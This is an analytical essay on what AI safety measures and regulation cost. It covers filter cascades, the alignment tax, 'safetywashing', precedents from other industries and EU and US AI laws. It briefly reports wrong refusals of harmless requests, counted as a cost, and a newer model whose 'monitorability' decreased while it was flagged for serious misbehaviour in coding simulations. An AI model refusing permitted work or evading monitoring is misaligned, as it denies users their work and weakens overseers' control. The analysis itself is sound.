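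Suppose a cheap filter costs $10 per million requests and an expensive one costs $500. Running the expensive filter on every request would add 25% to the bill. In a cascade, the cheap filter checks every request and the expensive one checks only those it flags. If it flags 2%, the cascade costs $10 + 0.02 × $500 = $20 per million requests.

The same sum should include wrong refusals. In the table, each one has an assumed cost of 25 cents in lost time or business for the user or the developer.

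| Per million requests | First system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $474 | $20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3,800 | 500 |
| Cost of those refusals at 25 cents each | $950 | $125 |
| Total | $1,424 | $145 |

If each wrong refusal costs 25 cents, wrong refusals cost more than the computing overhead in both systems. For the first system, this is true whenever a wrong refusal costs more than about 12 cents. A developer that reports only its computing overhead may therefore leave out the larger part of the cost.

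### Whether alignment research makes better models

Feedback training is the best evidence for Nelson's claim about alignment research. It turned a program that continued text into one that ordinary people could use, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues judged that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was better value than building larger models. If progress means wider use, this safety research contributed to it.

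Some critics see this success as the problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out their case. People prefer clever assistants, so training a model to satisfy their preferences partly trains it to be clever. The preferences that companies collect also tend to concern business tasks such as writing code and summarizing documents. On this view, "alignment" became a name for product development and sped up progress on the systems whose dangers it was meant to address.

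Nobody knows how much, if at all, feedback training has sped up AI development since 2022, because we can't rerun those years without it. Even if they agreed on the facts about InstructGPT, Nelson would count a more useful model as a benefit, while someone who thinks capability is already growing too fast would count at least part of that added usefulness as harmful to safety. InstructGPT does show that safety research doesn't have to slow a developer down. It is weaker evidence that making models refuse dangerous requests also makes them better, because most of its gain came from helpfulness.

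Ren and colleagues tested how far safety and capability overlap. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences among models, which they used as a capability score. For chat models, it explained about 71% of the variation. They then compared how models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and −100% would mean exactly opposite ones.

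| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Bias in hypothetical decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get round refusals | −31% |
| Not flattering the user (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

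About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on those tests by building a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The overlap also weakens one argument that safety and progress go together, since scores on two tests that measure nearly the same thing are bound to rise together. On the tests that measured something different, more capable models often did worse.

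A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. A high correlation is also compatible with an alignment tax, the capability a model loses through safety training. Ren and colleagues compared different models, whereas measuring the tax means comparing the same model with and without that training. Suppose a small model scores 40 for capability and 50 for truthfulness, and a large one scores 70 and 75. If safety training lowers each model's capability by 5 points, the large model still scores higher on both measures.

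They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test should report its correlation with capability, and that developers should claim safety progress only for improvements beyond what greater capability brings. They doubted that researchers would keep to a custom of testing methods on a fixed model, but the studies of reasoning models described above did keep the base model fixed and reported both safety and capability scores. Developers have also published unfavourable results. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledged in the new model's safety documentation that its "monitorability" had decreased.

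### Common errors in measuring the tax

Some reported gains are measured against weak baselines. Xie and colleagues report a 30.2-point gain for their rewording method, but this is relative to the training recipe that did the most damage. Relative to the model before any safety training, the method loses 9.1 points. Both numbers are correct, but only the second measures the tax from safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that uses 40 times less compute than its baseline. That baseline is a compute-heavy filter from the same project, not the older system, so dividing the older system's 23.7% by 40 would be meaningless. Bai and colleagues compared their trained assistants with raw text predictors, so some of the "bonus" may come from learning to follow instructions, which a developer would teach anyway.

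Tests can miss the harm that training does to a model, because an average score can hide a serious loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes how preference training affected a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks. The model stayed within 5 points of the original at extracting information and lost little at producing structured data, but it became much worse at routing requests. A cruder scoring method would have wrongly shown a general collapse. Training can also damage behaviour that nobody thought to test. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) examined four models with 29,568 test items and found that training a model towards one value, such as fairness, can shift its other values. Two methods that were equally successful on the intended value sometimes had very different side effects.

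**Staff time and delay.** The 1.6% computing cost of InstructGPT leaves out the wages of 40 contractors and of the researchers who trained and supervised them. Such costs are largely fixed, so small developers pay more per request. A safety team that costs $2 million a year adds $20 per million requests for a company that serves 100 billion requests a year, the same as the whole cascade in the worked example. For a company that serves one billion, it adds $2,000 per million and doubles the cost of running the model. The cost of delay is harder to estimate, because a developer that releases a model two weeks late loses two weeks of sales if customers go elsewhere but much less if they wait.

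## What regulation did to innovation in cars, aircraft, drugs and nuclear power

A law's effect on a whole industry takes years to appear, and most AI laws are too new to be judged this way, so both sides cite evidence from older industries. Nelson chose cars and aircraft, while critics of regulation more often choose drugs and nuclear power.

### Catalytic converters

The American Clean Air Act of 1970 is the best-known technology-forcing standard. Lawmakers set such standards beyond what existing technology can meet so that industry will invent something that can. The Act limited how many grams of three pollutants new cars could emit per mile over their first 50,000 miles. Dexter (1979) traced the results in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, written for the US transport department.

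| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for 1970 cars | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| The Act's limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| The Act's limit for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Limit in force in 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Average of four Volvos tested in 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Limit in force from 1982 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The 1970 Clean Air Act required 90% cuts in two pollutants within five years. Carmakers said they could not mass-produce the technology in time. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes a General Motors vice-president who told Congress in 1972 that putting catalytic converters on every 1975 model could conceivably cause a "complete stoppage of the entire production". General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, and production continued.

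The government also delayed and loosened the limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused a delay in 1972, but the carmakers sued, a court ordered new hearings, and in 1973 the agency granted one-year extensions with weaker interim limits. It granted another in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit dangerous sulphates, a fear that proved unfounded. In 1977 Congress put off the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram from 1981, two and a half times the original figure.

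Converters also needed a change in another industry that no carmaker could have arranged alone. Refiners added lead to petrol, and lead ruins a catalyst. In 1957 the carmakers' researchers thought it more practical to invent a lead-resistant catalyst than to remove the lead. The EPA chose to remove it, and from 1974 required new cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

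Converters added about $110 to the price of a 1975 car, when a typical new car cost around $5,000, and one observer put General Motors' development spending at about $215 million. Performance also suffered at first, because carmakers reduced nitrogen oxides by recirculating exhaust gas and delaying the spark, which made engines less powerful and made them use more fuel. The three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once, made both measures unnecessary. It works well only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel, so an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer keep the mixture at that ratio. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice-president called the device "a theoretical possibility". In 1976 Volvo's cars with this system beat the Act's original limits and used less fuel than dirtier Volvos of the same year.

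Technology had eased the trade-off between cleaner cars and other goals, and the law deserves much of the credit. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, president of the car industry's engineering society, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay extra for cleaner cars. But the law did not produce the idea of using catalysts to clean exhaust. Chemical firms already sold them for mining machinery in the 1950s, and California certified three catalytic devices for cars in 1964. Competition also helped, as Volvo and Saab adopted the three-way system partly to protect their American sales when Swedish costs were rising.

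The law also held back at least one rival technology. Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine that saved fuel and reduced two of the pollutants without a converter, but the engine could not meet tight limits on nitrogen oxides. Chrysler cut its planned 1976 output of these cars from 200,000 to 65,000, and some observers blamed the rules more than technical trouble. Comparisons of cars before and after the Act don't include this loss, because nobody knows how the engine would have developed.

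Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, though that figure reflects five decades of tightening rules and better engines. The converter case supports Nelson's claim that a standard can drive innovation, but not the claim that the standard cost nothing.

A later rule for the same industry was less successful. In 1990 California required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales there by 1998, and 10% by 2003. Regulators had to scale back the rule because carmakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price, and a National Academies review of the research calls it "a good example of overreach". The 1970 Act built on nearly two decades of work on catalysts, whereas batteries in 1990 were much further from what the California rule required.

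### Aircraft

The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly between US states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress began to abolish those controls in 1978, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress set up in 1958 to oversee safety, kept its powers.

Air fares fell partly because the government stopped setting them, and cheaper tickets did much to bring economies closer together, though Nelson credits regulation for this. Before 1978, airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control and charged far less than interstate airlines on similar routes. In *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995), Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares in 1993 were about 22% lower than they would have been under the old controls.

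Safety kept improving after the change. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) puts the worldwide risk of death at 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77, 1 in 750,000 in 1978–87 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. These are world figures, so they can't isolate the effect of an American law, but Nancy Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1992) found that accident rates in the United States also kept falling.

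It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from safety rules. Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with cutting the odds of a fatal accident from 1 in 25,000 departures in North America in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in the United States or Europe recently. But 1959 is an unusual starting point, because American jet airliners had entered service only in October 1958 and any new technology has early troubles. Engines, radar, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved over those 60 years, and only some of those improvements came from rules.

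The safety rules require aircraft manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If its failure alone could bring down the aircraft, the design misses the standard by a factor of 10,000. If two such sensors, independent of each other, would have to fail in the same hour for a crash to happen, the rate is once in 10 billion hours and the design passes.

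The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX with software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem, but it left MCAS out of their manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying. After the second, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months, so weak oversight led to deaths and also delayed the product. The affair cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

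### Drugs and medical devices

The case against regulation begins with drugs. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also gave the agency control over clinical tests and ended the rule that an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't respond in time. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 and 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

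To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman built a model that predicts the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He fitted it to data up to 1962 and used it to predict the years that followed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than actually appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He then weighed the value of the lost drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. The calculation leaves out any effect on drug safety.

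The weakness of Peltzman's method is that it counts the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, may have made doctors and companies more cautious. Better toxicology may have led companies to run more tests even without the law.

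These causes should have affected Britain too, and Britain did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared new drugs per dollar of research in the two countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 this fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British path, the law accounts for the remaining factor:

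5.9 / 2.8 ≈ 2.1.

In the fuller models, the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise. British output per research dollar then fell more than half by 1970–74, as Britain introduced its own requirement, while the American figure fell about a quarter. The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962. Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963, which would make the estimate too low. The comparison is still good evidence that the amendments had a substantial cost, though a smaller one than Peltzman estimated.

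Whether the 1962 law did more good than harm depends on whether the drugs it kept off the market would have worked. Peltzman took expert ratings to suggest that less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962, so the law had not mainly removed ineffective ones. The FDA later set up a review of about 4,000 older drugs, however, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the review covered many combinations of older ingredients as well as new chemicals. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* adds that the FDA had begun to ask for proof of effectiveness several years before 1962, which makes it harder to compare drugs from before and after the law.

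Thalidomide is a poor argument for the 1962 requirement, because the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the older law and the main changes that followed concerned effectiveness, as the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out. A better argument is that if doctors can't tell which drugs work, a company gains little by developing one that does. Patricia Zettler and colleagues argued similarly in the medical journal *JAMA* that FDA approval gives companies a reason to innovate (reported in Craven (2025), *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness*). Peltzman had also noted that certification could in theory raise the number of new drugs, but in his data the number fell.

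Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* found that easing regulation of generic drug approvals after 2017 lowered prices but discouraged innovation, presumably because inventors expected to lose sales to copies sooner. The benefit to consumers was larger than the loss of innovation.

Medical devices offer a cleaner test because the FDA relaxed its rules for some types and left others alone. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares them using difference-in-differences. Moving devices such as soft contact lenses from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and submissions to the FDA by 140–315%, with the largest increases among small and inexperienced firms. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly. When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from the middle class to the least strict one, innovation rose only modestly, but serious adverse events fell. Rogers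 attributes the fall partly to lawsuits, because firms could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had complied with FDA rules.

The percentages come from small numbers. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version, puts the first change at 15 more patents a year from a base of eight and calls the safety results "somewhat noisy". The results are for established products, and Rogers found that easing the rules early in a device's life, while engineers are still learning how it fails, can raise the risk.

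### Nuclear power

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors finished after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 typically cost nearly three times as much as those finished before it. Regulators had changed the rules during construction, which forced companies to redo finished work. But costs had been rising steeply before the accident, and in the 1970s and 1980s high interest rates and weak demand for electricity gave companies reasons to build slowly. Costs fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another, but critics of the study doubt the Korean figures, which come from the industry.

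*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down construction costs to separate the causes of their rise. More than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects also installed materials far more slowly than the industry had assumed. Regulation may have caused some of this slowness, since inspections and paperwork leave crews waiting, so even a detailed breakdown can't show exactly how much of the cost increase came from regulation.

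The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were licensed under a process that Congress and regulators had streamlined to avoid earlier problems. They still cost more than twice the original $14 billion estimate. Builders had started before the design was complete, and the main contractor went bankrupt. Regulation made American nuclear power more expensive, but the evidence does not support the claim that regulation alone destroyed the industry.

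### The Porter hypothesis and the wider economy

Any single industry may be an exception, so economists have also looked for a general pattern. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde (1995) made the case for environmental rules that became known as the Porter hypothesis. Economists now distinguish a weak version, in which rules cause innovation, from a strong version, in which the innovation more than repays the cost of the rules. If a rule costs a firm $10 million and leads it to invent a process that saves $4 million, the result fits only the weak version, because the strong version requires savings of more than $10 million.

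Critics replied that a firm would have adopted such a profitable process without a law. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers have limited time and information, and miss opportunities. In terms of the possibility frontier, Porter and van der Linde think many firms are well inside it, while their critics think most are close to it.

Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, tested the idea on American manufacturing industries. When an industry's spending on compliance rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%. They found little sign of an effect on patents. Firms may have done the extra research only to comply, and possibly at the expense of other projects. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven countries. Strict rules led to more environmental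 research, which improved business results, but by less than the rules cost. Stefan Ambec and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* and judged it fairly clear for the weak version and mixed for the strong one.

Rules that have nothing to do with technology can also affect innovation. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, followed 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms that patented generally rose with size but dipped just below 50 employees. Exporters usually patented more when their foreign markets suddenly grew, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

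To get a national figure, they treated the rules as a tax τ on profit. Above the threshold, patents rose with firm size only 94.9% as fast as below it. In their model this ratio equals

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)),

where η describes how quickly extra research runs into diminishing returns. With η = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so 1 − τ = √0.949 ≈ 0.974, and the tax is about 2.6%. The model then implies that the rules lower innovation across the economy by 5.7% and annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. (Aghion and colleagues gave 5.4% in an earlier version, so both figures circulate.)

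The dip below 50 employees is solid evidence, but the national figure depends on assumptions. The estimated loss rises to 9.2% if η is 1.3 and falls to 2.9% if η is 2. The model treats the rules as a tax, so it leaves out any benefit to workers. The loss was confined to incremental patents. Firms near the threshold were no less likely to produce radical inventions, perhaps because only a large success makes crossing it worthwhile. In contrast, Griffith and Macartney compared branches of multinational companies in different countries and found that stronger job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation.

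### Which conditions hold for AI

The successful rules had several things in common that the failures mostly lacked.

| Rule | Measurable target | Known harm | Free choice of means | Feasible deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Grams per mile | Smog | Yes | Yes, after extensions |
| California's zero-emission rule, 1990 | Share of sales | Smog | Little | No |
| Aircraft safety rules | Failures per flight hour | Crashes | Mostly | Approval before sale |
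| Drug amendments, 1962 | Proof of the maker's claims | Ineffective drugs | Little | Open-ended review |
| American nuclear rules, 1970s | Partly | Radiation leaks | Little | Rules changed during building |

Honda illustrates the value of letting carmakers choose how to meet a limit. In December 1972 the EPA certified that Honda's new engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. This also made it harder for Ford and Chrysler to tell Congress that the limits were impossible to meet. But five cases are too few to tell which of the four conditions mattered most, and anyone who looks for common features after seeing the results will find some.

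For AI, the answers differ from one harm to another. Biased hiring software is closest to the car case because the harm is familiar, an auditor can compare how often a system selects equally qualified people from different groups, and a rule can leave the remedy to the developer. How often a model refuses dangerous requests can also be measured, though a test score may not predict what determined attackers can do. A deadline for better filters would also have been feasible, given how much Anthropic reduced the computing its filters need.

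Rules against catastrophic misuse or loss of control meet fewer of the conditions. Aircraft engineers can calculate how likely rare failures are because they have long records of how often each part fails, but nobody has such records for an AI system that has learned to deceive its developers. There is also no equivalent of grams per mile, because many safety tests mostly measure capability, as Ren and colleagues found. Lawmakers therefore can't yet define what industry has to achieve, which makes a technology-forcing standard a less promising tool against these dangers but doesn't make the dangers smaller.

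Every kind of AI rule is hard to time. Carmakers had five years under the 1970 Act, and about ten in practice, to change a product whose basic design stayed the same. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a rule that names a particular test or technique may be out of date before it takes effect. But Rogers's result on immature devices is a reason to review AI early, since strict review is most useful while people are still discovering how a technology fails.

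People can support almost any view of AI regulation if they choose the precedents after the conclusion. Eguiluz and colleagues cite aviation and thalidomide, and write that "No field with major public implications has flourished without a regulatory framework". Governments end up regulating nearly every such field, so the sentence would be true whether regulation helped or not. They also describe the 1962 amendments without mentioning the fall in new drugs. An opponent who cites Peltzman and nuclear power but leaves out the catalytic converter makes the same mistake. It is fairer to decide first what makes a precedent similar to the proposed AI rule, and then count every case that fits. For example, someone who picks technology-forcing standards for cars has to include California's rule of 1990 as well as the Act of 1970.

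## What AI safety laws cost developers

Most cost figures for AI safety laws are still forecasts. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and Congress has debated since 2025 whether to override such laws.

### What the laws require, and of whom

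The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

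The high-risk duties depend on a system's use, not its size. The law firm Cooley lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. The provider must set up a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product), keep technical documentation, check that the system complies with the Act, register it in an EU database and monitor it after release. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank critical of the Act, described these duties as they appeared in the first draft, and the final Act kept them.

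California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to make sure they could shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that its rules were based on a model's size and cost and did not account for how people used it. A year later he signed SB 53, which drops the audits and the shutdown requirement and relies mainly on disclosure.

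New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. Lawfare described that bill as requiring developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, then signed it in December 2025.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
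| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of such models, with extra duties for the largest | Documentation; for the largest, testing and incident reports | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses | Quality system, documentation, monitoring | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Took effect in January 2026 |
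| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in 2027 |

### The 17% estimate and how it became €31 billion

The most quoted cost figure comes from a study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. They estimated that the EU's draft AI Act could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. For a system worth €170,000, which the Commission took as typical, that is about €29,000. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave lower figures for the same system, at €6,000–7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000–7,500 to verify them. Haataja and Bryson (2021) explain in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission used the study as its main source but sometimes read its figures differently, for example by leaving out some kinds of cost.

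Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation then produced the figure that made headlines, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also wrote that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had misused its study. CEPS said he had probably multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment, although the main duties would apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS had assumed that these were 10% of the total, and the Commission expected 5–15%.

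The result is very sensitive to that share. Scaling Mueller's total in proportion gives:

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 100%, as in the headline figure | €31 billion |
| 35%, Mueller's estimate of the high-risk share of the economy | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 10%, as CEPS assumed | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion |

CEPS argues that 35% is far too high, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for instance, it covers software that marks students or decides who gets a place, but not every program a school buys. Even €3.1 billion is probably too much, since the 17% applies to a firm that does nothing the Act requires until the law forces it to. A firm that already checks its system for accuracy has no new cost for that check.

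The forecast that investment would fall by almost 20% is even harder to defend. If a tenth of systems become 17% more expensive, total AI spending rises by 1.7%. Investment would fall that far only if investors reacted very strongly to such a small increase, or if far more systems counted as high-risk. Mueller himself said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

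Mueller also warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000, or about 40% of its yearly profits. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission official called this false, but most of the sum can be traced to a CEPS estimate that a new quality management system costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller seems to have added the top setup estimate to one year's maintenance. Commission staff left the system out of their own assessment, saying that most companies that make AI already have one. Many established makers of medical devices do, but a young software firm may not, so some companies could face much higher costs than the average.

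Comparing the full €400,000 with one year's profit also exaggerates the burden, because the firm pays the set-up cost only once. Over five years, the system would cost €110,000–137,000 a year, or 11–14% of profit for Mueller's business, whose profits must be about €1 million. This is still a serious expense, but the firm can reuse the system for its next product.

### The same cost for a small firm and a frontier developer

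A fixed compliance cost burdens small firms most, as the wages of a safety team do. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) models a company with 150 staff, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million of spending on AI research. The table uses the upper CEPS estimates to compare this company with a hypothetical frontier developer that spends €10 billion a year on research.

| Cost as a share of research spending | Small firm | Frontier developer |
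|---|---|---|
| First year (€401,400) | 11.8% | 0.004% |
| Each later year (€71,400) | 2.1% | 0.0007% |
| First year, if compliance costs the larger company 100 times as much | n/a | 0.4% |

If a software developer costs €80,000 a year, the small firm's first-year bill would pay for five of its 50 developers. The frontier developer could spend 100 times as much on compliance and still use a much smaller share of its budget. This gives some support to Vance's suspicion that large companies can easily bear rules that hurt their smaller rivals.

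But the cost depends on whom a law covers. Intellera's firm would pay nothing under SB 53, because its revenue is far below $500 million. SB 53 probably also costs the largest developers little, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before it passed. Their new costs come mainly from reporting incidents and keeping promises they could previously have dropped. Because the law mostly requires what these developers already do, it may also add little safety at first.

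Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that early rules can also stop people from trying approaches that would have turned out better. Estimates of compliance costs would not include this loss. The paper's example is nuclear power, where by 1962 the American regulator accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". This favoured light-water reactors, which experts at the time did not consider the most promising design for either efficiency or safety.

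Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the AI Act's first draft, more than 100 pages long, never mentioned large language models. They would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable, and otherwise prefer liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Lawmakers corrected the omission by adding a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024, but this took three years. Liability has a weakness too, since no company could pay damages that exceed its own value after a catastrophe.

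### Whether Europe has lost products or investment

American companies have delayed several AI products in Europe, but the reasons they gave mostly concerned privacy and competition laws rather than AI safety laws. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. In June 2024, Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant when the same regulator asked it to delay training on users' posts. Apple held back its new AI features in Europe that month and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. In July, Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text, and told Axios that the problem was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and not the AI Act.

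These delays were a loss for European users, but most were temporary. Apple's features and Meta's assistant had both reached Europe by April 2025. A company's stated reason for a delay is also weak evidence of the true one, because a company that wants a law changed gains from blaming that law.

Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk duties affect products or investment, because the duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a study could at most look for firms that changed their plans in advance. The main alternative is to interview firms. *Making digital regulation work*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a study in which the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute questioned 23 European AI providers, including Mistral, about the technical standards that accompany the Act. Such interviews can show which requirements firms expect to find difficult,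 but not whether those firms grew more slowly than similar ones elsewhere. Both organisations also have an interest in lighter rules, since one is a trade association and the other is linked to an investor.

The Act's new timetable may allow a better study. Rules for hiring and education software will start eight months before those for AI in toys and medical devices, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare the two groups during those eight months.

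### The Digital Omnibus

The EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also extended simplified documentation to some medium-sized companies and exempted most AI in machinery from the Act's high-risk rules. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The Omnibus made the law stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

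According to Cooley, the delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system "accurate", into tests that an engineer can run. Without one, a company might pay for the wrong tests and still break the law. The postponement is therefore good evidence that unclear rules are costly, but little evidence of what the duties cost once they are clear.

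Supporters nevertheless expected large savings. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though this figure covers privacy, data and cybersecurity laws as well as AI. When the Council of the EU adopted the AI amendments, Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, said they would support legal certainty, innovation and growth, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

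The AI part of the savings is smaller, and accounts differ on where it comes from. Eunews (2025) attributed at least €225 million a year to lighter documentation for smaller companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) attributes almost the same sum, €222.75 million, to ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. If the Centre is right, most of the estimated saving comes from less staff training, and the figure is of almost no use for estimating the cost of making a high-risk system safe.

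The Centre's main criticism is that the Commission counted the savings but not the drawbacks. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money and might have to adapt again. The Commission also didn't estimate the harm that people might suffer during the delay, when a faulty hiring or credit system would face fewer checks. One proposal would have saved only €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, by no longer requiring companies to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers rejected this change and simplified the registration instead.

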